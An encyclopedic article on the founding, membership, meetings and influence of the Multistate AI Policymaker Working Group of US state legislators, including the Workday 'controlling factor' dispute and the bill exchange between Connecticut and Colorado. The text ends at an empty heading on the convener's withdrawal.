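# The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group: founding, membership and growth

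## How the group was formed in 2023

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group is a bipartisan forum in which US state legislators and their staff learn about artificial intelligence and compare ways of regulating it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, led its formation in 2023, and by October 2024 it included more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. It meets mostly online and partly in private. The group cannot make law, so members use what they learn to decide what, if anything, to introduce in their own legislatures.

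The group's founders were reacting to inaction in Congress. Congress could have set one national rule for the use of personal data or AI, but by 2023 it had passed no comprehensive law on either. Legislators from the group complained about this in a 2024 open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They pointed out that the last major federal privacy law dated from 1998 and dealt with children online. In June 2026, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, by the law firm Wiley, still described "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" for AI.

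When Congress doesn't act, each state legislature writes its own bills. At least 25 states introduced AI bills in 2023, and 14 had adopted resolutions or enacted laws by late July, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, cited in *Local governments are using A.I. to send kids to magnet school* (Haigh, 2023). Companies that operate nationally call the likely result a patchwork of state laws whose definitions and duties differ, so a product that complies in one state may not comply in the next. *California leads the country in AI regulation* (Axios, 2023) quotes Matt Lenz of BSA, a software trade association, as saying that "having 50 different standards makes it very difficult".

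Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator from Colorado and Maroney's closest partner in the early work, did not fully accept that complaint. He argued on a law firm's podcast, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), that companies tend to apply the strictest state's rule everywhere. He said many people saw cookie notices on websites before their own state had any law requiring them. Still, he wanted common definitions too, for reasons that went back to an earlier round of legislation.

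### From privacy bills to AI

In 2021 Rodriguez sponsored the country's third comprehensive consumer privacy law. Maroney, who had been trying to pass one in Connecticut, then contacted him and asked, as Rodriguez told Regulatory Oversight, "How do we get it done?" Maroney's bill became law in 2022 after three years of effort, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024). Legislators in other states followed, and a loose circle of privacy bill sponsors began asking one another which definitions they had used and why, what had gone wrong, and what they would change.

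Maroney described the exchange similarly at an AI governance conference in late 2023, IAPP reported. The idea for the group came to him while he was working on the privacy bill and talking to Rodriguez. He found that they needed to share more than knowledge of the subject, and they also compared tactics for passing a bill and ways to make sure the businesses it covered could comply. "When you're in different states, you get in your own state silo," he told the audience, adding that people in one state don't necessarily know what other states are working on. Direct contact let him check what he was hearing about other states' work.

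David Stauss, a privacy lawyer outside the group who appeared with Rodriguez on the podcast, traced the idea to states' experience with privacy laws. After California passed its law, other states tried different designs. An Oklahoma bill required consumers to opt in, while Colorado and Virginia both started from a Washington State model but ended up with different laws. Stauss considered it close to a miracle that the state laws became roughly compatible, and he described the thinking behind the AI group as "let's not do it the hard way again". Legislators would meet before drafting bills to agree on basic terms, starting with the definition of AI, which he called "a huge battle" in writing these laws.

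The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* gives a less flattering account of the same history. It described Maroney's privacy law as the dominant model of "industry-friendly" legislation, which many other states copied partly because of Maroney's work across state lines. Common definitions make compliance easier whether or not they protect consumers well, and states can copy a weak definition as readily as a strong one. The privacy precedent shows that legislators could align their laws without Congress, but alignment alone does not determine whose preferred text they adopt.

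### Connecticut starts with its own government

Maroney's first AI law covered only the state's own use of the technology. Senate Bill 1103 passed the Connecticut Senate by 36 votes to 0 on 11 May 2023 and the House by 149 to 0 on 30 May, according to LegiScan's *CT SB01103* (2023), and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 7 June. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023) required state officials to list every AI system in use by state agencies before the end of the year and publish the list. From February 2024, no agency could introduce a new system without first assessing whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, which is harm that falls unequally on a group, even if unintended. The courts had similar duties.

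The original bill would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence, an advisory board and two dedicated officers. Legislators dropped that structure and gave the work to existing departments, as Mahdavi and Ferguson explained in *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*.

"We're starting with the government. We're trying to set a good example," Maroney said during the floor debate in May, according to Haigh. Connecticut also had a local reason to start there. A clinic at Yale Law School had found that public bodies in the state were already using AI to assign students to magnet schools, set bail and distribute welfare benefits, and that the public knew little about how the algorithms worked. By late October, officials conducting the state's own inventory had reviewed more than 800 of about 1,400 programs and found only five that used AI, Maroney told the Hartford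 Business Journal (*Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*).

SB 1103 dealt with government use of AI, and Maroney planned a bill for 2024 that would cover private companies. Companies sell the same hiring and automated lending software across the country, so differences between states' definitions of AI matter more for such a bill than for a law that binds a state's own agencies. Definitions shared with other states would make his bill easier to defend.

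The act also set up a separate Connecticut working group of 21 industry representatives, academics and officials. Maroney was one of its chairs, and its report was due by 1 February 2024. Pluribus News, an outlet that covers state politics, later reported that Maroney's 2024 bill drew on both this group and the multistate one.

### From the plan to the first meeting

In May 2023, when SB 1103 was still before the legislature or had just left it, Maroney told Pluribus News that he planned to convene lawmakers from several states, according to the outlet's 2024 article *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By early August, he intended to work that autumn with lawmakers in Colorado, New York, Virginia, Minnesota and elsewhere on model legislation, a draft bill that legislators in several states can adapt and introduce. Haigh reported that the draft would include "broad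 guardrails" and address product liability and impact assessments of AI systems.

The first public announcement came at NCSL's annual summit in Indianapolis, held from 14 to 16 August. Maroney sat on the panel "Artificial Intelligence: Are We Ready?", according to LexisNexis' *State Regulation of AI in the Spotlight at 2023 NCSL Legislative Summit* (2023). The AI discussion drew a crowd that spilled into the hallway. That week, Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* reported that lawmakers had created a "task force" to develop bills with unified language for the public and private sectors. Its members included lawmakers from Colorado, California, Texas, Florida and Minnesota. Maroney was one of its leaders, and Rodriguez spoke for it.

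This was almost certainly the working group under another name. That is an inference, because Axios did not mention FPF or name the task force, but the leaders, aim and timing all match. The five states that Axios listed were also all represented on the steering committee list that the working group published in October 2024. The Hartford Business Journal was still referring to Maroney's "multistate AI task force" in late 2023, when the group had been meeting for some weeks.

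Despite the setting, the working group was separate from NCSL's own task force, which was older. On 10 August, days before the summit, NCSL (2023) released a primer on regulating AI, prepared with input from its cybersecurity and privacy task force, a bipartisan group of 34 legislators and five legislative staff. By late September the task force had added artificial intelligence to its name. The agenda for a meeting in Washington, NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2023), lists its co-chairs as Thomas Alexander, a South Carolina Republican, and Jacqui Irwin, a California Democrat. Neither Maroney nor Rodriguez led it. Axios also described the working group as a new effort, whereas the task force already existed.

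The working group and the NCSL task force had people in common. Irwin signed the working group's 2024 open letter, as did Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky Republican on the task force, and by 2025 Maroney was the task force's vice chair, according to Pluribus News' *Q&A*. NCSL is the legislatures' own organisation and has staff who research and write reports, but the working group had no staff and needed someone to organise it.

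The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) took on that job. It is a non-profit think tank in Washington that brings companies, academics, civil society and officials together to discuss data and privacy. A slide deck by its staff, *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, listed more than 220 companies, more than 55 academics, more than 20 advocates and civil society groups, and five foundations as supporters. Most of FPF's money comes from the private sector, which mattered in the later dispute over its role. As convener, FPF handled administration and helped find speakers, while the legislators set the agenda.

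The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) gave its reasons on *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the web page it launched for the group in October 2024. It said that states were legislating quickly because there was no federal law, which raised the question of how to write protections that were both appropriate and consistent. FPF had therefore "volunteered" to help lawmakers communicate and share ideas, and it considered itself well qualified because it had experience bringing together industry and its critics. This explanation, written a year after the meetings began, is plausible but limited. Companies, by far the largest category of FPF's listed supporters, had also been asking for consistent state laws.

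The group first met online on 14 September 2023. The meeting gave an overview of AI, generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and how people were using them, according to an invitation Maroney shared with Pluribus News (*AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states*). More than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states were taking part that autumn. Maroney planned at least four or five more sessions, one every other week, where members would hear from experts and review existing frameworks for regulating AI.

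### 2022 or 2023?

The legislators who signed the open letter wrote that they had been "working together since 2022", the year before that meeting. Rodriguez, speaking more than three years later, also dated the first talks about AI to that year ("I think in 2022"). Reports from closer to the time give 2023. The legal blog Byte Back (2024) dated the workgroup to the summer of that year, and Pluribus News put it in the autumn.

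The 2022 and 2023 founding dates can mostly be reconciled if the earlier work on privacy is counted as part of the group's history. The Record wrote in early 2024 that Maroney had led a multistate working group on privacy and was "replicating" the effort for AI. Rodriguez remembered a looser set of colleagues who kept in touch, but both accounts put several of the later members in regular contact by 2022. It is less clear whether they were discussing AI that year. Rodriguez also said that the emergence of ChatGPT turned privacy legislators towards regulating AI, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, which leaves little of the year for such talks. The best reading is that the 2022 date refers to these relationships, and perhaps to some early conversation about AI, and that the group became an organised body, with a convener and a schedule, in September 2023.

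### What the first members wanted

Three weeks after the first meeting, four of the participants publicly explained their thinking at an event that was the basis for Pluribus News' *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws*. None of them expected Congress to act. The House of Representatives had just removed its Speaker. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative who had sponsored Texas's privacy law that year, said he had "zero faith" that Congress would act on AI before his legislature met in 2025 or even 2027.

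He also pointed to privacy, saying that states had waited to act while companies collected hundreds of thousands of data points on every citizen. Maroney likewise concluded that legislators needed to start earlier on AI.

They differed on where to begin. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate from Virginia and a lawyer who had worked in the technology industry, wanted to sort uses of AI by risk and start with areas such as health care and criminal justice, where decisions directly affect people's lives. Capriglione was thinking of a package of bills for 2025, and was also interested in training a workforce for AI, which he thought every state could agree on. Maroney wanted broad rules on accountability and transparency as early as 2024, though he expected the work to take years. In October, Axios reported that the group as a whole was trying to produce a bill template with shared definitions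 that any state could use as a starting point.

Rodriguez was the most cautious of the four. He worried most about the use of AI in employment decisions, but he admitted that he was still tired from passing the Colorado privacy law and warned that trying "to do it all at once would be a humongous lift". The following year he sponsored the Colorado AI Act, which covered housing, lending, health care and education as well as employment. He has since defended the act as consistent with his warning, telling Regulatory Oversight that it was meant as a "chassis" of risk assessments and disclosure on which legislators could later build separate bills for each industry.

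## Who joined, and how fast membership grew

The working group grew from more than 60 legislators in September 2023 to more than 200 members in October 2024. It never published a full membership list, and the evidence for its size is a few totals that do not all count the same people. The largest came from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), which announced an "expanded" group on 21 October.

| Date | People | States | Source | Does the figure include staff? |
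|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | More than 60 | Nearly 30 | Pluribus News | No, legislators only |
| 3 October 2023 | About 90 | Roughly 30 | Axios | Yes |
| Early October 2023 | More than 90 | More than half | Pluribus News | No, "state lawmakers" |
| Late 2023 | About 100 | Almost 30 | Maroney, at a conference of IAPP | Yes |
| May 2024 | No figure | Nearly 30 | Byte Back | Not applicable |
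| 21 October 2024 | More than 200 | More than 45 | Future of Privacy Forum | Unclear: "state lawmakers", but staff could join |
| 1 November 2024 | More than 200 | 47 | Communications Daily | Unclear: "state legislators", but staff could join |

Axios and Pluribus News published nearly the same membership figure in the same week of October 2023. Axios counted legislators and staff together, while Pluribus News described them all as lawmakers. Axios is probably right, because Maroney also included staff in the figure he gave the IAPP conference later that autumn. If so, some of the apparent growth from 60 to 90 within three weeks came from adding staff to the total.

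Growth over the whole year is uncertain for the same reason. Pluribus News wrote in October 2024 that the group had "more than doubled in size". The figure of 200 is more than triple the original 60 legislators, but only double the 100 lawmakers and staff that Maroney reported in late 2023. Doubling is the safer description, because the 200 probably included people who were not legislators. Bracy described the members in *US state AI legislation in 2025* as "state lawmakers and other government officials".

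Nobody seems to have published a count of members for the spring or summer of 2024. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) referred to "dozens of legislators". Byte Back's May figure of nearly 30 states described a group that had started the previous summer, so it may repeat the 2023 count. If the figure was up to date, most of the growth to more than 45 states happened in the five months before FPF's announcement.

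Pluribus News attributed the growth to inaction in Congress. Maroney also had reason to recruit widely because Governor Lamont had objected to Connecticut acting alone. "You should have us do this as a collective," Lamont said in May 2024, according to Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations*. A group that covered nearly every state was one answer to that objection, but it didn't persuade Lamont, whose office said that autumn that his position had not changed.

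By then only Alabama, Indiana and North Dakota were missing, and Maroney told the same outlet that lawmakers in two of those states might be interested. Legislatures outside the group also took up AI. Indiana set up a body to study AI in 2024, and both Indiana and Alabama passed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video.

The reported total did not rise further. In January 2025, *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*, by FPF chief executive Jules Polonetsky (2025), still gave the number of states as more than 45. Maroney said in Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025) that the group was "on pause" by April because FPF had withdrawn.

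### Who could join

Any state senator, representative or state-level public official in the United States could join, as could their current staff. The Future of Privacy Forum listed no other conditions on the group's web page. Maroney told the IAPP conference that many members had no background in technology, and that the few who did, including one who had worked at Microsoft, helped the others through the harder issues.

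Because entry was so open, the totals show how many people were interested enough to take part, but not how many came regularly. The state counts don't measure regular attendance either. Communications Daily reached 47 by excluding the three states that had never participated, and Polonetsky counted the states whose policymakers had joined discussions "over the last year". Both methods could include a state whose only participant had stopped attending.

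### Many states, few legislators in each

The 50 state legislatures had 7,386 seats in August 2024, according to NCSL's *2024 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2024). Two hundred legislators would hold 2.7% of those seats, and the group's share was lower if some of its 200 members were staff or officials. Across 47 states, 200 members would average about four per state.

The number of states measures the group's breadth, and one participant is enough to add a state. Depth is the share of a particular legislature that takes part. A single member would make up about 2% of Nebraska's 49-seat legislature but less than a quarter of 1% of New Hampshire's 424-seat legislature. The group needed breadth to share definitions widely, since legislators in a state with nobody in the meetings were less likely to hear of them. Passing a bill depends more on depth, because the sponsor needs a majority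 in each chamber and usually the governor's consent.

Senior members can partly make up for a small membership. Rodriguez was majority leader of the Colorado Senate, and Capriglione chaired a Texas House committee on AI, as Pluribus News reported in *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation*. But even Maroney, who led the group, could not get his 2024 bill through his own legislature. The bill passed the Connecticut Senate 24 to 12, according to Newsday (2024), then died without a House vote because Lamont threatened to veto it.

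### The steering committee

FPF named the 11 people on the steering committee, which set the group's agenda. Maroney chaired it. The other six Democratic lawmakers were Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The three Republican lawmakers were Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas.

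The remaining member, Maureen Mahoney, was deputy director of policy and legislation at the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator. She gave California a place on the committee but did not represent its legislature, which was working on its own bills. Axios had pointed out in October 2023 that the agency and a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan seemed to propose different standards on whether an automated system had to control an important decision or only help someone make it.

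### The open letter of December 2024

FPF did not name the ordinary members, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas later complained about this. The closest thing to a public membership list is the open letter that 62 state lawmakers from 32 states published through IAPP on 12 December 2024. According to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers pen bipartisan op-ed on AI regulation*, members of the working group wrote the letter.

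The signatories described benefits of AI, such as helping radiologists find tumours earlier, but argued that public distrust could hold the technology back. They cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. They believed safeguards would build the trust needed for wide adoption, and that states should provide them because Congress probably would not.

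They then set out three shared beliefs, as the text on the IAPP website shows:

- Strong consumer privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives.
- Humans must be able to oversee AI systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

The three beliefs leave open which decisions are consequential, what a company would have to disclose and who would enforce the rules, so legislators who disagreed about almost every detail of a bill could sign the statement. Some signatories planned to release draft bills in January 2025, but the signatories also stated that a model bill by one member did not imply endorsement by any other. A signature therefore shows support for these principles and for state regulation in general, but is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

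The letter is an incomplete guide to the membership. It has less than a third as many signatories as the 200 members FPF had announced, and none from 15 of the 47 participating states. All ten lawmakers on the steering committee signed except McFarland. The list may also include people who seldom or never came to meetings. Martin Looney and Bob Duff, the two top Democrats in the Connecticut Senate, signed along with Maroney. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney, Duff & Maroney Sign onto Multi-State-Authored Artificial Intelligence Op-Ed* (2024) presented this as support for a coming Connecticut bill and did not mention Looney or Duff attending the group.

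Sixteen of the 32 states had a single signatory. Connecticut and Virginia had five each, and Maryland and New Mexico had four each, so together they accounted for 18 of the 62 signatories.

### How bipartisan the group was

Maroney, FPF and most reporters called the group bipartisan, which is accurate in the simple sense that members of both parties took part. Three Republicans helped to run the group, including Capriglione, who was drafting a broad AI bill, and Hughes, who was sponsoring an Alaskan bill on election deepfakes and government use of AI.

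Neither public list shows the near-even party split that "bipartisan" can also suggest. Republicans made up 30% of the lawmakers on the steering committee. They held about 55% of state legislative seats in late 2024, according to figures from Ballotpedia (2024), an online encyclopedia of US politics.

Among the letter's signatories the Republican share was only about 16%. The letter gives names, states and titles but no parties. Matching the names to party affiliations produces ten Republicans:

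- Shelley Hughes (Alaska)
- Don Parsons and John Albers (Georgia)
- Kanani Souza (Hawaii)
- Whitney Westerfield (Kentucky)
- Daniel Zolnikov (Montana)
- Valerie Gaydos (Pennsylvania)
- Giovanni Capriglione (Texas)
- Todd Pillion (Virginia)
- Jarred Cannon (West Virginia)

The other 52 were Democrats, counting Brian Cina of Vermont, who was also a Progressive. This count could be off by one or two names, but that would not change the result much. If the signatories had matched the party balance of state legislators as a whole, about 34 would have been Republicans.

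The imbalance also makes the number of states a weaker guide to the group's ability to pass laws. Republicans controlled the legislatures of New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wisconsin, by NCSL's August 2024 count, yet only Democrats signed from those seven states. In South Dakota, Democrats held four of the 35 state Senate seats, so the state's signatory, Liz Larson, could bring ideas home from the group but had little chance of passing a bill without Republican partners.

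The letter may understate Republican participation. Signing a public call for regulation could be more awkward for a Republican than joining a private discussion, because the party was moving towards deregulation in Washington. McFarland, a Republican, helped to lead the group but did not sign. The panel Maroney chose for an online news conference in April 2024 was more evenly split, with four Democrats and three Republicans due to appear. One of the Republicans, Todd Jones of Georgia, could not get in because lobbyists had obtained the link and filled the virtual room. Because Maroney picked the speakers, the panel is weaker evidence of the group's makeup than the letter.

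Democrats and Republicans worked together in the group, but they could still split over AI bills in their own states. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's 2023 bill on government use of AI unanimously. The vote on the 2024 bill, which also covered private companies, was 24–12, matching the Senate's split between Democrats and Republicans. Stephen Harding, the Republican minority leader, complained that senators were being rushed and feared "unintended consequences" for businesses and residents. In Texas, by contrast, the group's most prominent Republican was preparing his own bill for a Republican-controlled legislature, and Pluribus News thought the bill could become a model for other Republican states.

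## What happened in the meetings and what they were for

The public seems to have had no way to watch any of the group's working sessions until January 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from the rules FPF published and participants' later accounts of a few sessions.

### How a meeting worked

The steering committee chose the topic and the agenda. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) then helped it find speakers, who could come from industry, universities, civil society or regulators in the US and abroad. Experts who wanted to speak could send their research to Tatiana Rice, FPF's deputy director for US legislation. FPF says it reviewed these submissions and passed them to the committee where appropriate. The committee had the final say, but FPF had some influence over who was considered because it did much of the searching and the first screening.

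Open sessions alternated with closed ones. The open sessions were for lawmakers, their staff and invited experts, who gave presentations and joined roundtable discussions. Only lawmakers and their staff could attend the closed sessions, where they discussed their difficulties and the approaches they were considering.

All sessions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people use what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it. FPF described a stricter version, in which participants could not share detailed information about the conversations with anyone outside the session, including other FPF staff. FPF also said the group had no contact with FPF's member companies and organisations unless the committee invited one of their experts to speak. These rules let legislators admit what they didn't understand, but also make it hard to find out whether a company's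 presentation changed anyone's bill.

AI was the main subject, starting with the introductory overview in September 2023. The group also covered data privacy, enforcement, workforce training, the regulation of government and business, and intimate images shared without consent. In January 2025 Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, described in general terms what he had heard, without naming anyone, as the rule required. He wrote that many legislators were optimistic about AI, thought a federal standard would be best, and wanted to concentrate on serious, concrete risks. His account may be right, but it is close to the position he set out for FPF in the same article.

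The meetings were frequent for a group of part-time participants. In autumn 2023, Maroney planned to hold one every other week. A year later, Pluribus News reported that the group met "bimonthly", which can mean twice a month or every two months, but Maroney told The Middletown Press that autumn, in an article republished by Government Technology, that the legislators had been "meeting twice a month". It is unclear whether they kept up that pace during the spring, when most legislatures are busiest.

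### Workday and the "controlling factor"

On 1 March 2024 a Workday executive presented the group with the company's ideas for regulating AI. Workday sells human resources software, including AI hiring tools, to more than half of the Fortune 500. A company spokesperson confirmed the presentation to The Record, which had also obtained a model bill, marked confidential, that Workday was promoting to state lawmakers. The Record found very similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

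Critics objected most to the phrase "controlling factor" in Workday's draft. The draft covered an automated tool only if it was meant to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone. An employer might use software to rank 500 applicants and have a recruiter interview the top ten. The software would in effect have rejected 490 people, but the employer could argue that the recruiter controlled the decision and that the law didn't apply. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told The Record that the wording created "a loophole that swallows the entire law".

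Scherer and other advocates also complained that the draft relied on impact assessments, which companies could carry out themselves, instead of independent audits, and that it gave workers no right to sue.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and decisions in which an informed person uses AI but remains accountable. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill, and that his own bill was still being refined.

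The argument was about how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, described three common thresholds:

- **Facilitating a decision** is the lowest. Industry representatives fear that it would cover spreadsheets and calculators.
- **Substantial factor** is in the middle. Industry finds it unclear, while civil society groups find it too weak.
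- **Controlling factor** is the highest. Civil rights groups fear that companies would escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's choice.

There is some evidence that employers use the leeway a threshold gives them. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite a study of 391 employers there, which found only 18 audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and some may have ignored the law, so the study doesn't show how many audit reports and notices were missing because of the law's wording.

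Rice and colleagues traced "controlling factor" to a 2023 California bill, AB 331, which did not define it. The phrase was public months before the working group first met, but Workday may not have borrowed it from the bill, since the company said it had worked on AI regulation since 2019. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 331, introduced a new version in 2024, a Workday lobbyist said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

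Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, later tested The Record's comparison on a much larger set of bills. They compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, including Workday's, and counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of the model's sentences. Their results largely agreed with The Record's, but Maroney's bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), fell below the threshold, and an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed was above it. They found five bills similar to Workday's from 2024 and only one from the first months of 2025.

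The Connecticut result doesn't necessarily contradict The Record. Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, while The Record's report dates from early 2024, when SB 2 was still changing. That September, Rice and colleagues credited SB 2 with introducing "substantial factor" into state AI legislation. The most likely explanation is that Maroney began with wording close to Workday's and moved away from it. Pham and colleagues' finding partly clears Maroney, and it is more convincing because their study was a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of whose lawyers had criticized Workday in The Record.

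This is good evidence that Workday influenced individual legislators. Maroney considered its draft, Bauer-Kahan accepted its help, and Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, told The Record he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. The evidence about the working group is much weaker. Legislators introduced all six bills between 8 January and 15 February 2024, so a presentation on 1 March cannot have supplied their wording.

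Workday also didn't need the group to reach state lawmakers. One of its lobbyists, Chandler Morse, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that he was holding "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Members may still have passed the language to one another when they compared drafts. No one has published evidence that they did, and the confidentiality rules would make such evidence hard to find.

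### From Connecticut's bill to Colorado's law

SB 2 is the clearest example of bill text moving from one member's state to another. It died in Connecticut in 2024 after Governor Lamont threatened a veto, but Rodriguez used it as the model for a Colorado bill that became law the same year. In a policy brief on the Colorado AI Act, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that Rodriguez's bill "closely follows the framework" of SB 2.

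Both bills dealt with algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an automated system. They placed duties on developers, who build AI systems, and on deployers, who use them to make decisions about people. Colorado also adopted the term "substantial factor" and defined it to cover an AI system whose output assists in making a consequential decision and can alter the outcome. Under that definition, the software that ranked 500 job applicants would probably be covered even though a recruiter made the final choice.

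In 2026 Colorado scaled the law back with SB 189, which replaced the duties of care, risk management programmes and risk assessments with transparency requirements (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, 2026).

Maroney later borrowed from Colorado in turn. He told Communications Daily that his 2025 bill included some of that state's provisions, along with others from a California law on the data used to train AI. The working group was meant to encourage this kind of exchange.

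The group's own contribution is less clear. Maroney and Rodriguez had been trading advice since 2021, two years before the first meeting, and could have shared a draft without the group. SB 2 did draw on the group's discussions, as well as those of Connecticut's own working group. Maroney also said that California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota had passed laws in 2024 with some component of his bill. Only Colorado's is known to have been modelled on it, and legislators in the other three states could have arrived at similar provisions independently.

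### The public forum of January 2025

In December 2024 Maroney said the working group would release a model bill in early January and hold a live-streamed forum on 13 January, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024). The forum took place on 27 January, two weeks later than planned. The programme, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group*, set out two two-hour sessions that anyone could watch on YouTube. Members had appeared together at a public forum in April 2024, but this time they were taking comments on specific drafts.

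The programme listed two drafts, Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and a "High-Risk AI" framework based on legislation by Maroney and Rodriguez. Witnesses also commented on Connecticut's new bill, which added provisions to the general framework.

Maroney, as chair, selected the speakers, but a lottery chose among members of the public who had asked to take part. Each speaker had five minutes, followed by up to ten minutes of questions from lawmakers. Speakers were asked to recommend changes and compare the drafts.

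In *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, complained that "the vast majority" of the invited witnesses represented industry and offered ways to weaken the bills. The programme lists a smaller majority, with eight of the 15 speakers coming from technology companies or their trade associations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Workday. Five came from consumer, labour or digital rights groups, and the other two were from Duke University and the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation. Scherer, who had criticised Workday's draft the year before, spoke on the same day as a Workday representative.

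Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, described the model bill on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include AI developers. Her comments show that the bill regulated high-risk AI and used the terms "algorithmic discrimination", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". The last term is the middle threshold from SB 2 and Colorado's law, not the "controlling factor" wording that Workday had promoted. Connecticut's version added rules on technical documentation and on labelling AI-generated content.

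Abbate called the model "a thoughtful approach" but wanted narrower definitions. She argued that algorithmic discrimination should mean measurable, demonstrable harm. She also thought the education section was so broad that cautious schools might stop using helpful tools for teaching and administration. She preferred the Texas bill's shorter wording on enrolment and educational opportunity. She said the labelling rules should be removed entirely because developers could not control what happened to content after it left their systems.

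Consumer and privacy groups wanted changes in the opposite direction. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) lists its objections to broad exemptions and overly generous affirmative defences, which let a company avoid liability by proving certain facts. The federation also asked for more money for enforcement and a private right of action, which would let people sue companies themselves. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also asked for a private right of action, along with broad definitions without loopholes and a ban on algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's (2025) report of her presentation doesn't name the event, but she was the last speaker on the forum's programme and the week matches.

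The drafts also differed from each other, although the group was trying to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The Texas bill regulated "distributors" as well as developers and deployers, and Abbate warned that the division of responsibility among them was unclear. It also exempted some systems with human oversight, which she thought could create loopholes, and proposed an AI council with the power to make rules. Capriglione and Maroney had been in the same group since 2023, and their bills shared many terms, but a company operating in both states would still have had different duties in each.

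### Was the group trying to write a model bill?

FPF said on its page that the group's primary goal was "a shared understanding of technology and related policy issues", and that the group did not aim to advance specific policies, frameworks or proposals. Maroney had wanted more from the start. In October 2023 he told Axios that he hoped the members would "develop some good model legislation", which states could adapt to their own interests. A year later, he told Communications Daily that the goal was a basic legislative framework that states could replicate, so that companies could comply more easily.

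FPF stated in a disclaimer that members, including those on the steering committee, could file bills or publish model legislation on their own initiative. This would not imply endorsement by other members, the committee or FPF. The legislators repeated most of this in their open letter of December 2024.

The disclaimer is convincing about endorsement. There is no sign that the group ever voted on a bill, and the forum presented two competing drafts to its members. A Republican who joined to learn about AI was not committing to Maroney's framework. Polonetsky also said that FPF drafted no bills and did not press lawmakers toward a particular approach, although he hoped the conversations would lead to laws that were more alike.

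It is less convincing as a description of what the group was for. In the same open letter, the signatories wrote, "We are working together on legislation for 2025". Maroney told Pluribus News that the working group would unveil the model bill, and the group then held a public forum on it. The group's chair chose the speakers, and FPF hosted the programme on its website. The bill had considerable collective support for a private initiative. Although the group endorsed nothing, its leaders used it to develop and promote a common text.

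Other legislators were taking up that text or something close to it. By mid-January 2025, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) had identified 11 similar bills in seven states. The bills typically required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, and notice to consumers when AI was a substantial factor in an important decision. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that the group's regular video calls had built a consensus around the core of the Colorado and Connecticut bills.

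Members could still disagree despite that consensus, even those on the steering committee. In February 2025 Katie Fry Hester told a Maryland Senate committee that the group had facilitated discussions about AI consumer protection, and that states were now considering "various models". She explained in *Testimony in Support of SB936* (2025) that her own bill followed Virginia's most closely. She also warned that loopholes in the bill would let industry avoid large parts of it, and asked her colleagues to consider amendments from advocacy groups.

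## The convener's withdrawal in February 2025 and what followed

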